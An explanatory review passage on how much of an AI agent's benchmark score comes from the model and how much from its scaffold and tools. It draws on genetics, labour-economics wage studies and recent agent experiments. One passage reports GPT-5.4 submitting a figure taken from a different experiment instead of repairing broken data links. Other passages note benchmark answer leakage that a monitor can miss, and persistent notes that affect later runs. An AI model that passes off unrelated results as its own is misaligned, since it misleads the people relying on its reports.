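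Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how well different scaffolds preserve the relative standing of the same models on the same tasks, with 1 as perfect agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Still, splitting a joint score into two factors may be a fair approximation for one kind of task and a poor one for another.

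### The model's share of a score

People often ask how much of an agent's success is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, but *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that researchers rarely answer this directly. It describes a framework called Corral that varies the two independently on the same tasks to measure each one's contribution. This experiment fills in the table P(m, a), but a scaffold has a single contribution across models only if the table is additive.

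The standard objection to such questions comes from the debate over heredity and environment. The psychologist Donald Hebb compared the two to the sides of a field in 1953, and repeated the comparison in a 1958 textbook. Gavan Tredoux's *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (2019) quotes the textbook, where Hebb says that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking "how much the width of a field contributes to its area". Hebb considered both 100% important because their relation is multiplicative. An agent also can't work if either part is missing, since a scaffold without a model has nothing to run and the weights alone produce no text.

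Tredoux, who defends high estimates of heritability, replies that logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(area) = log(length) + log(width)

The area of a rectangle is additively separable because its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the two sides. But this sum doesn't determine how much of the area is due to each side. For a field 3 metres by 4, the logarithm of the shorter side is 44% of the logarithm of the area. If the same field is measured in centimetres, the figure is 49%. The percentage changes because changing the unit adds a constant to each logarithm. Additive scores for models and scaffolds are arbitrary in the same way, since adding 5 to every f(m) and subtracting 5 from every g(a) leaves every prediction unchanged. Separability can therefore support the claim that replacing model A with model B is worth as much as giving A a browser, but not the claim that the model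 is responsible for 60% of a score.

When the two factors interact, even comparing differences no longer works. In his 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, it is absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

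Geneticists had tried to avoid this difficulty by asking instead how much of the difference between individuals goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on which genes and environments are in the population. The scaffold example shows how large this effect can be. When the four scores of models A and B are measured in percentage points and weighted equally, the choice of model accounts for 3% of the variance, the scaffold for 71% and the interaction for 26%. Adding a model C that scores 10% and 15% raises the model's share to 93% and lowers the scaffold's to 4%, although nothing about A, B or either scaffold has changed.

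Lewontin's alternative is the "norm of reaction", a table or curve that gives the outcome for each genotype in each environment. For fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many of these curves cross. P(m, a) is the same kind of object. Lewontin makes an exception to his objection for additive effects, because then the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and the analysis does recover something general. Even then, the shares of variance depend on how widely the genotypes and environments in the population vary.

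Shares of variance can still answer a question about a stated population. Tredoux points out that in a set of rectangles with the same width, height accounts for all the differences in area. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, also accepts that one factor may cause more of the variation across a population, even though crediting either factor in a single case makes no sense. But Northcott argues that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this. Hardy and colleagues explicitly treat their models as a sample of frontier models and their scaffolds as a sample of contemporary ones, and include a term for the interaction between them. Such an estimate can help a buyer choosing among similar systems decide whether to spend more time comparing models or scaffolds.

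Splitting a joint score into two factors does not show what a new scaffold would do. Lewontin makes the same point about inherited disorders, where a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely with a simple change in the environment. For two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO, Ge and colleagues used results from running every model with the same scaffold. Differences between scaffolds therefore account for none of the variation in those results, however much a different scaffold might change the scores.

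## Workers and their tools in economics

Unlike a benchmark score, a worker's output often has a natural unit, such as bushels, finished chairs or dollars. Once the unit is fixed, whether a better tool adds more to a strong worker's output or to a weak one's is a factual question. Economists have studied it for more than half a century, and their records now cover millions of workers.

Economists start from the production function, y = F(s, k), which gives the output y from any combination of a worker's skill s and tools k. The marginal product of tools is the extra output from a little more k while s stays the same. Skill and tools are complements if this marginal product rises with skill.

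### A worked example

Suppose that each finished item takes 1/s hours of a worker's own labour and then 1/k hours on a machine. Output per hour is

y = 1 / (1/s + 1/k)

With s = 1 and k = 1, each item takes two hours, so the worker finishes 0.50 items an hour. If a new machine raises k to 4, the machine stage takes 15 minutes and output rises to 0.80 items an hour. The same machine raises the output of a worker with s = 2 from 0.67 to 1.33. It saves each worker 45 minutes per item, but the more skilled worker makes more items in the time saved. However fast the machine, a worker's output cannot exceed s items an hour.

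This function belongs to a family with constant elasticity of substitution:

y = (a·s^ρ + b·k^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If tools become 1% cheaper relative to skill, a firm raises its ratio of tools to skill by about σ%. In the example, a and b are 1, ρ is −1 and the elasticity is 0.5. Perfect substitutes, y = s + k, have an infinite elasticity. Cobb-Douglas, the form most textbooks use, has an elasticity of 1. With equal weights, it is y = √(sk).

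| Production function | Skill 1, tools from 1 to 4 | Skill 2, tools from 1 to 4 | Added output | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s + k | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 3 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| √(sk) | 1 to 2 | 1.41 to 2.83 | 1.00 and 1.41 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| 1/(1/s + 1/k) | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.30 and 0.67 | 1.6 and 2.0 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, the better tools double everybody's output, so skill and tools are separable in logarithms. They aren't separable in levels, because the skilled worker gains more output. In the machine example, the skilled worker gains more on both scales, but the function is still additively separable in the sense of the previous section, because 1/y = 1/s + 1/k. Evidence that tools and skill are complements therefore doesn't show that the two factors can't be separated, though it does mean that a tool's value depends on who uses it.

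Economists also have a rule for dividing output between the worker and the tools. In a competitive market, a firm pays each input its marginal product, and if doubling both inputs doubles output, these payments add up to the whole output. In the machine example, a worker of skill 2 with tools of 1 earns a third of what the pair produces. With tools of 4, the same worker, still at skill 2, earns two thirds because skill is now the scarcer input. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, the worker's share would be one half in both cases.

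### Equipment and skilled labour

In 1969 Zvi Griliches used regional differences in workforce skills to find that capital complements skilled labour more than unskilled labour. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (1997), in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, built this idea into a model of the American economy. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour was about 1.67 for unskilled workers and 0.67 for skilled workers. Cheaper equipment thus replaces unskilled workers fairly readily and makes skilled workers more valuable. In their model, changes in the measured inputs account for nearly all the variation in the skill premium (the extra pay skilled workers earn) over 30 years. They softened "nearly all" to "most" in the version published in 2000.

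Capital-skill complementarity has persisted but is not universal. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, found strong evidence for it in more recent data. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, fitted the same model to 53 American industries separately and found it in 44. The relationship may have been reversed in nineteenth-century manufacturing, since the more capital-intensive factories of 1880 employed a larger share of low-skilled workers. Whether tools favour skilled workers seems to depend on the tools and the work.

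These estimates treat all skilled workers as one input and all equipment as another, so they can't show how a particular tool affects a particular worker.

### Computers and pencils

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used American surveys from 1984 and 1989 to compare the wages of individual workers who did and did not use a computer at work. In 1989, computer users earned 38% more per hour than non-users. Adjusting for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits reduced the gap to 21%, and also adjusting for detailed occupation reduced it to 14%. Krueger put the premium at roughly 10 to 15% and tentatively concluded that using a computer caused it.

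Krueger argued against the idea that the wage premium for computer use arose because employers gave computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Between 1984 and 1989, the share of workers using a computer rose from 25% to 37%. If the most able workers had received computers first, the new users should have lowered the average ability of computer users, and with it the premium. Instead, the premium rose slightly.

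DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, answered with three large German surveys that also covered other tools. The premium for using a computer in Germany was similar to the American one. But people who used a pen or pencil at work also earned 11 to 13% more than people who did not, after the usual adjustments. The premium was 12 to 14% for using a telephone and about 10% for sitting down at work. Users of hammers, screwdrivers and other hand tools earned about 10% less. A pencil costs almost nothing, so an employer who could raise a worker's output by 12% by supplying one would have done so long ago. DiNardo and Pischke concluded that these premiums mostly reflect unmeasured differences between workers and jobs, and that the computer premium may too.

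They also answered the argument about newcomers. Rewards for skill in general were rising in America during the 1980s, so anything that merely marked out skilled workers would have shown a rising premium. In the German survey of 1979, about two thirds of the people who knew how to use computers did not use one at work, yet they earned about 14% more than others.

A better method is to follow the same people as they start using the tool. DiNardo and Pischke cite a French study in which the computer premium was 7% when different workers were compared, but under 1% when each worker's pay was compared with their own earlier pay. In a British study, about two thirds of the premium remained, but everyone in the sample was the same age, so the study could not adjust for experience. The pencil result shows that the original comparison would have produced a premium whether or not computers raise pay,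 though it does not prove that computers have no effect, as DiNardo and Pischke acknowledge. A comparison of AI agents has the same weakness if the developers with the strongest models also write the best scaffolds.

### Workers who change firms

Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, applied the same-worker comparison to employers. They had pay records for more than a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms, and wanted to know whether some firms pay more because they are generous or because they hire people who would earn well anywhere. Economists now call their method AKM, after their initials. In its standard form, it assumes that

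log wage = worker effect + firm effect + effects of measured traits + error

A firm's average wage can't separate the first two terms. Workers who change firms make it possible to separate them, because the worker's own effect stays the same while the firm's effect changes. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that the model predicts the same percentage change in pay for any two workers who move from firm 1 to firm 2, however different their wages are. A worker who moves from firm 2 to firm 1 should see the exact reverse of that change.

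Economists can also compare two firms through a third. Suppose workers who move from firm A to firm C gain 12 log points in pay (a log point is 0.01 in the natural log of pay, or about 1 percent for small changes), and workers who move from B to C gain 5. Then B pays 7 log points more than A, even if nobody has moved between them. But if a firm's workers never leave and it never hires, no amount of data can show whether the firm pays well or its workers are good. The method therefore works only within a connected set, a group of firms linked by moves. It also assumes that workers don't move because of temporary changes in their pay or because they suit one firm unusually well. Economists still dispute this assumption.

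In *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality*, Card, Heining and Kline (2013) tested whether the two effects add, using records of about 17 million full-time male workers in each of four periods. They sorted workplaces into quarters by the pay of a mover's co-workers. Between 2002 and 2009, men who moved from the bottom quarter to the top gained 47 log points, and men who moved from the top to the bottom lost 43. If men had mainly moved to workplaces that suited them personally, movers in both directions would have tended to gain.

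Card and colleagues then gave every pairing of a worker and a workplace its own term, which allows for any departure from additivity. This improved the fit only a little. The pairing effects had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 log points, and in the last period their variance was about a tenth of that of the workplace effects. They also divided workers and workplaces into ten groups each and calculated the average error for each of the 100 combinations. All the average errors were below 1%, and the largest were among the lowest-paid workers and the lowest-paying workplaces.

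Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2018), in *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, sorted about 600,000 men in Sweden into six types and their firms into ten classes, and let the gain from each class vary by type. An additive formula explained 74.8% of the variance in log earnings, and one with all the interactions between worker type and firm class explained 75.8%. Lower-paid types gained the most from working at a high-paying firm. In a simulation that assigned workers to firms at random, average log earnings rose by only half a log point.

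Comparing the interaction's one percentage point with the total variance in earnings makes the additive model look slightly better than it is. Differences between firm classes accounted for only 2.6% of that variance, and an interaction worth one point is not small next to that. Differences between workers accounted for 60%, and the additive formula predicts Swedish earnings well largely because who the worker is matters much more than where he works.

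Firm effects are also hard to measure when few people change employers. On the same Swedish data, the original AKM method attributes 32% of the variance to firms, because chance changes in the pay of a few movers look like differences between employers. In Austria, *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between workers' types and those of their employers, where AKM had suggested none. In *Firm Wage Effects*, Kline (2024) recommends reporting the size of firm effects instead of their share of the variance, since shares are hard to compare between datasets with different amounts of noise. In America and Europe the standard deviation of firm effects is around 20 log points. Kline still considers the additive model a remarkably accurate, if imperfect, summary of how pay changes when workers move.

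Even if wages can be split into a worker's part and a firm's part that add together, output may not split the same way. Card and colleagues point out that some workers with little bargaining power may be much more productive in one workplace than another, yet see little of the difference in their pay. Unions in Sweden may have a similar effect by keeping pay for similar workers close across firms. The wage studies are therefore better evidence that the method works than that skill and tools contribute separately to what people produce.

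### Models in the place of workers

The same design applies to a model that runs in several scaffolds, with the model as the worker and the scaffold as the firm. The change in a model's score when it moves from one scaffold to another estimates the difference between the scaffolds, and running other models in both can check that estimate. The design still requires a connected set. If a developer's model has run only in that developer's scaffold, and no other model has run there, nobody can tell whether a high score comes from a good model or a good scaffold.

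In some ways a tester is much better placed than a labour economist. People choose their employers, but a tester can run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so the results don't depend on why a model "moved" and there are plenty of moves to compare. The model's weights also stay the same from one scaffold to the next, whereas a person who changes jobs is older and has learned something from the last one. The tester observes success at the task directly, rather than through a wage that also depends on bargaining. With repeated runs, the tester can also measure how well each model suits each scaffold.

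The production functions are harder to apply to AI models, because tools differ in how they relate to skill. A code interpreter is close to a perfect substitute for a model's own arithmetic, so a model that adds badly has more to gain from it. In a long repair job, a file editor is more like the machine in the worked example, because it speeds up one stage but the model still has to find the fault. So there may be no single answer to whether tools and model strength are complements.

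Whether a tool can be copied also affects who gets it. Suppose the two workers in the worked example have one good set of tools (k = 4) and one poor set (k = 1) between them. Total output is 1.83 if the skilled worker gets the good set and 1.47 if the other does, so an employer has a reason to give the best tools to the most skilled workers. This is one way the pattern behind the pencil premium can arise. If the good set is software, the employer can copy it for both workers, which raises output to 2.13 and removes the need to choose between them. Inference compute is different because every token costs money, so an operator still has to decide which model or task gets the larger budget.

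Easy copying also weakens the link between a tool's value and what people pay for it. DiNardo and Pischke note that a competitive labour market rewards only scarce skills, so workers earn nothing extra from a technology that everybody else can use equally well. A scaffold that anyone can download may greatly increase output without raising its users' wages. Its effect would then show up in a controlled test but not in wage data.

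The comparison is weakest when developers retrain a model on its tools. AKM treats the worker effect as fixed over the period of study, though Card and colleagues allow for learning on the job as long as it doesn't predict who moves where. A developer that trains a model inside its own scaffold is deliberately creating a match effect, the kind of effect that was small among German workers. The retrained model has new weights, so it counts as a new worker, and the old model's scores with other scaffolds may not predict how it will perform. A tester has to run the new model in at least two scaffolds to find out how much of the improvement remains outside the developer's own.

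## Experiments that add internet access, code execution or memory

The simplest experiment on affordances keeps the model and the tasks fixed and adds one tool or one kind of access. It compares two entries in the same row of the table P(m, a). Both use the same weights, so the difference can't come from better models getting better tools, which was the problem with the wage premium for pencils. In practice, developers often add several tools at once, and their benchmarks score only the answer, not what else the system can now affect.

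### Search and code on a hard exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 academic questions, some with images, at the limits of what specialists know. Developers often publish a model's HLE scores both with and without tools. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected four such pairs of scores from Anthropic and OpenAI documents. Anthropic made the first three models in the table, and OpenAI made the fourth.

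| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Set-up with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | Search, page fetching and code; up to 1 million tokens, no compaction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Same tools; up to 3 million tokens, with compaction |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | Presumably as for Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | OpenAI's own |

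With 2,500 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, so tools did raise all four scores. Mythos 5 has been two versions behind since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, but it is still a cleaner test case than Fable 5, the version on general release. Fable 5 has the same weights, but safety classifiers can pass some of its questions to Opus 4.8, so a Fable score may mix two models.

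A model tested without tools can still have other affordances. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 could use up to a million tokens per question with or without tools. Some questions took over an hour without tools, which is longer than Anthropic's public interface allows, so a customer could not reproduce even the lower, no-tools score.

In the table, Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trails it by 0.2 with them. The 0.2-point gap is well within chance, so the apparent reversal of rank may not be real. The two models also had different affordances in the tests with tools. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the settings for Mythos Preview, which had three times the token limit of Mythos 5 and compacted its context every 50,000 tokens.

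Some of the gain may come from answers posted online. HLE's creators chose questions that a quick internet search would not answer, according to a description reproduced by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. But they also published the questions, and websites now discuss them. It would not take many leaked answers to matter, because Mythos 5's gain is a net 138 questions, or about 13% of those it missed without tools.

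Anthropic tries to keep models from finding HLE answers online in two ways. It blocks websites known to discuss the exam in both the search and page-fetching tools. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads every transcript and flags runs that seem to have taken an answer from a page about the exam, and confirmed cases count as wrong. These measures put into practice the ban on ready-made answers from the philosophical debate. The blocklist covers only the sites Anthropic knows about, and the reviewing model can miss a copied answer. A confirmed case also counts as wrong even if the model would have answered correctly unaided. To measure how much leaked answers raise scores, a tester would have to run the exam with the blocklist on and off, or write new questions that nobody has posted.

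These scores also can't be used to separate the effect of search from that of code, because the models received both together. GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real PDF documents, comes closer to isolating code. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the prompts, 72.7% with an internal harness, and 87.6% with Python tools. The first increase came with a change of harness, so only the last 14.9 points can plausibly be attributed to Python. The long-addition test in *AI-rithmetic* isolates code better, because access to the interpreter was the only thing that changed.

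A score with tools shows even less about how much the tools helped when there is no matching score without them. Vellum, a software vendor, reports HLE results with tools from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. These scores rank the two systems, but Astra could be behind because it knows less or because it searches badly. Comparing results from different testers doesn't solve the problem. Artificial Analysis reports 55.5% for Fable 5 and OpenAI's table reports 63.8%, but the gap can't safely be attributed to tools because the testers' settings may also differ in other ways.

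All these experiments show higher performance. Search and code also expand what a system can access and affect, but an exam that grades only final answers doesn't measure this. A system that submitted a form on a stranger's website before giving the right answer would get the same mark as one that gave the same answer after only reading a page.

### A placebo tool

Adding a tool can raise a model's score for reasons other than the information the tool returns. The tool's description may prompt the model to look around more, or its output may reveal the answer format that the grader expects. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tests coding agents with a placebo to account for such effects, as drug trials do.

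The agents had to read a bug report and name the functions that somebody would need to change to fix the bug. An agent succeeded if its first ten answers included all the right functions. Bellam fixed the hypotheses, tests and sample sizes in October 2026, before drawing the 500 test tasks, and ran nine open-weight models five times on each task with each set of tools. The basic tools could search the program's files for a string of text, read them and list folders. The added tools were an embedding search, which finds code similar in meaning to a query, and a code graph, which lists the functions and classes connected to a given one. The results for one model, Qwen3-4B, are typical of those that gained:

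| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bug report only | 7.1% |
| Basic tools | 11.4% |
| Basic tools and code graph | 19.2% |
| Basic tools and embedding search | 21.8% |
| All of them | 21.4% |

The embedding search accounts for the gain. For most models, the code graph added nothing measurable on top of it.

In the placebo condition, the added tools kept their names, descriptions and output format, and the agent kept its limit of 30 rounds, but the tools returned code chosen at random from the same program. For most models, the success rate with the placebo was within 1.1 percentage points of the rate with the basic tools alone, but the placebo lowered the scores of two small models by 2.0 and 4.4 points. The real tools beat the placebo for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Gemma 4 12B, failed to submit any answer in more than half of its runs. The gain therefore came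 from the information in the tools' output, and having more tools to call did almost nothing by itself.

Part of the gain comes from the added tools printing names that a model can copy. Qwen3-4B wrote at least one location in a valid form in 44% of its runs with the basic tools and 83% with the full set. When Bellam counted only runs with a location in a valid form, the gains of the Qwen3 models shrank to 2 or 3 points. That comparison is biased, though, because the tools change which runs are counted. The placebo also printed names in the right format and still did worse, and with the real tools all nine models got better at the easier task of naming the right files.

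The tools helped mostly because the model saw the right code more often. The agents could already read every file, so the tools gave them no new access. The study is therefore an unusually pure case of an affordance that changes only performance.

Access sometimes helped very little without a good way to search the material. On tasks that programmers created after the models' release, Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.7% of the time with the bug report alone and 18.7% with the basic tools. Many bug reports include the name of the faulty function, so the model can do fairly well by repeating that name. A larger model benefited much more from the same access.

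The gain from the tools also depended on whether the model was set to reason in writing before acting. The full set of tools raised Qwen3-4B's score by 10.1 points with this "thinking" mode off, but by 5.2 points with it on. So even for one model and one set of tasks, a tester can't assume that a tool adds a fixed amount to the score.

### Tools that lower scores

Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested five models as web agents on simulated websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. Without tools, the agent clicks, types and reads pages. With tools, a single call can replace a long series of clicks. They ran three scaffolds with tools on and off. On the WebArena benchmark, GPT-5 got these results:

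| Scaffold | Who wrote the tools | Average tools per site | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 437 | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 8 | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 88 | 39.2% | 37.4% |

The human-written tools, which call the websites' own programming interfaces, raised all five models' scores on this benchmark by 12 to 20 points. Tools that other models had written were much less reliable. Either of GPT-5's two losses could be due to chance, but GPT-5 also scored lower with both sets of tools on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena. On the forum, GPT-5's score fell from 47.4% to 37.7% with tools that GPT-4o had written for WALT, but was 48.2% with tools that GPT-5 had written itself. The forum has only about a hundred tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

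Lou and colleagues compare model-written tools to distillation, because the tools consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Such a tool gives the model using it some of the ability of the model that wrote it, so a model that is already better has little to gain. A tool that forwards every question to a stronger model is a more extreme version of this.

But an agent could ignore a useless tool, so having one need not do harm. Lou and colleagues trace much of the trouble to tools that do too much. SkillWeaver's library includes many long procedures for narrow jobs, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale. These depend on the page being in a particular state and leave the agent less room to reason. The agents never called a large portion of them. Big libraries and poor tools can also make agents use more tokens and take more actions.

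WALT's tools raised Mistral Large 3.1's score from 35.3% to 40.2% but lowered GPT-5's. If GPT-5's loss is real, no rescaling could separate these scores into a capability factor and an affordance factor. It would also mean that adding an affordance can't be treated as just adding an option, since a system may succeed less often even though it could do more things.

The benefit of a tool also depends on the system it is added to. GPT-5 with the human-written tools in Hybrid-Agent did slightly worse than GPT-5 in WALT with no tools. A later model may not need the tool. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, and that Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that supplied only vision.

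A web agent can already press any button on the page, so most of these tools changed how well it performed without expanding what it could do on the site. The human-written tools may be an exception, because a website's programming interface may accept operations that have no button. WebArena checks only whether the task succeeded, so its scores would not show whether an agent had used such an operation.

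### Memory and context management

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on both whether the agent finishes and how few actions it needs. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that manages the model's context.

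Context management by itself gives a model no facts about a game and no additional moves, so the 37-point gain from it is an improvement in performance without wider access. But Buntz's comparison covers one model and an adapter made for that developer's models, so it can't show how much another model would gain from similar help. This uncertainty affects rankings such as the one in OpenAI's announcement, which, according to Vellum, put Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those scores compare the models themselves only if Opus 5 also had a context manager that suited it.

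Compaction has a less consistent record. Anthropic left it off when it tested Mythos 5 on DRACO, a set of 100 research questions, because it does not help significantly there. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic turned it on, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. The agent had a budget of 10 million tokens but a context window of 1 million, so it could not have used most of its budget without compaction. Switching compaction off would have reduced both its memory and its usable budget, so any drop in the score would not have shown which reduction caused it.

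Anthropic's tests of several agents working together on BrowseComp offer indirect evidence about memory. In one arrangement, a lead agent started a fresh sub-agent for each part of the job. In two others, the agents kept their context throughout the problem. At every level of accuracy Anthropic chose, at least one of these two used fewer tokens than the first arrangement. Anthropic suggests that the fresh sub-agents used tokens to re-establish context. The arrangements also differed in whether the lead agent had to wait for the others, so these tests don't isolate the effect of memory either.

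The effect of notes that carry over from one task to the next is even harder to isolate. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents revise their own scaffolds over three rounds on 20 practice tasks per programming language, then tested them on 50 others. The weights stayed fixed, and the scaffold included a small memory for lessons that might apply to other tasks. For most combinations of model and language, the agents solved more of the new tasks with the revised scaffolds than with the minimal starting scaffold. But they could also change their prompts, tools and workflow rules, so the overall gain can't be credited to memory.

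Notes that persist between runs also let an agent affect what a later run does, even after the operator has ended the first one. A benchmark that starts every task in a clean environment and scores each one separately does not measure this effect.

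## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Swapping a model's scaffold keeps the weights and tasks the same but changes several affordances at once: the standing instructions, the tools, the handling of old tool results and the stopping rule. The reported effects range from halving a model's score to no detectable difference, both on versions of the SWE-bench benchmark.

### Two grids with opposite results

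*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases in which changing the scaffold greatly changed a model's score. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing programs, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model.

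Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different teams with different budgets built the public scaffolds, so we can't tell from these gaps which part of a scaffold causes them. They also ran their own experiment, which tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each combination twice. The minimal scaffold did not compress the context or retry failed tool calls. The fullest one did both, checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

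Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a grid of the same shape on 642 tasks from a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. They used three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and three existing scaffolds. The averages from the two grids point in opposite directions:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each scaffold | Minimal 53.2%, improved 58.0%, full 63.2% | mini-swe-agent 94.3%, Pi 92.2%, OpenCode 95.2% |
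| Average for each model | GLM-5.1 58.2%, GPT-5.4 59.0%, Kimi K2.6 57.2% | GLM-5.3 96.2%, Kimi K3 97.1%, Inkling 88.5% |
| Range across scaffolds | 10.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Range across models | 1.8 points | 8.5 points |

The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked models close together on a public leaderboard and included a deliberately bare scaffold. Dan and colleagues included one clearly weaker model, Inkling, and no scaffold stripped down for the experiment. Which factor accounts for more of the variation depends on which models and scaffolds are sampled, as Lewontin argued about genes and environments.

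Zhang and colleagues also count six rank reversals among the models, the most possible in a grid of this size. But no model led another by more than 5 points in any scaffold, and chance could easily produce leads that small on 100 tasks.

Dan and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. The last figure understates how much the scaffold mattered, because it is a share of the variance in single pass-or-fail results, and about 65% of that variance is not explained by any of these factors. It corresponds to the 3-point range in the table. Most of that range comes from Inkling, which solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. GLM-5.3's solve rate varied by about 1 point and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Both solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little.

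### One scaffold, two models

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested several models on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code behind published papers. Two of the models got these results:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 36 | 37 |
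| OpenCode | 32 | 33 |
| CORE-Agent | 39 | 20 |

Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 did better in OpenCode, by 13 tasks. No rescaling of the scores can turn a reversal like this into separate, additive effects of model and scaffold. The reversal is also unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6's results differed between the two scaffolds on seven tasks, and it did better in CORE-Agent on all seven. If each difference were equally likely to favour either scaffold, all seven would favour the same one with a probability of only 1 in 64. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning effort in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, but in Codex the same change in effort made a difference of only one task.

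Repairing a fault in the scaffold can become part of the task, so the same scaffold can hurt one model and not another. In one task, the agent had to reproduce an accuracy figure for a classification program, but in CORE-Agent the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 did not repair them. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6, also in CORE-Agent, replaced the broken links with correct ones and got the right answer. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran into a different fault, a crash caused by an overlong folder path, and fixed it.

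The scaffolds also led the same model to work in different ways. GPT-5.4 read its answer off a plotted figure in 1% of its runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. When the paper's code failed, agents fixed the specific fault 82% of the time in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent, where they otherwise tended to rewrite the code. On the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, direct fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. However, the strategies were not randomly assigned. An agent may rewrite the code because its repairs have already failed, in which case the gap overstates the benefit of always attempting a repair.

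Equal scores can hide such differences. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Some of those outcomes might also have differed between two runs in the same scaffold.

### Reruns and null results

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much results change when the scaffold stays the same. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with the same setup. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best overall, and the scaffolds' averages across the seven models were within 1.5 points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

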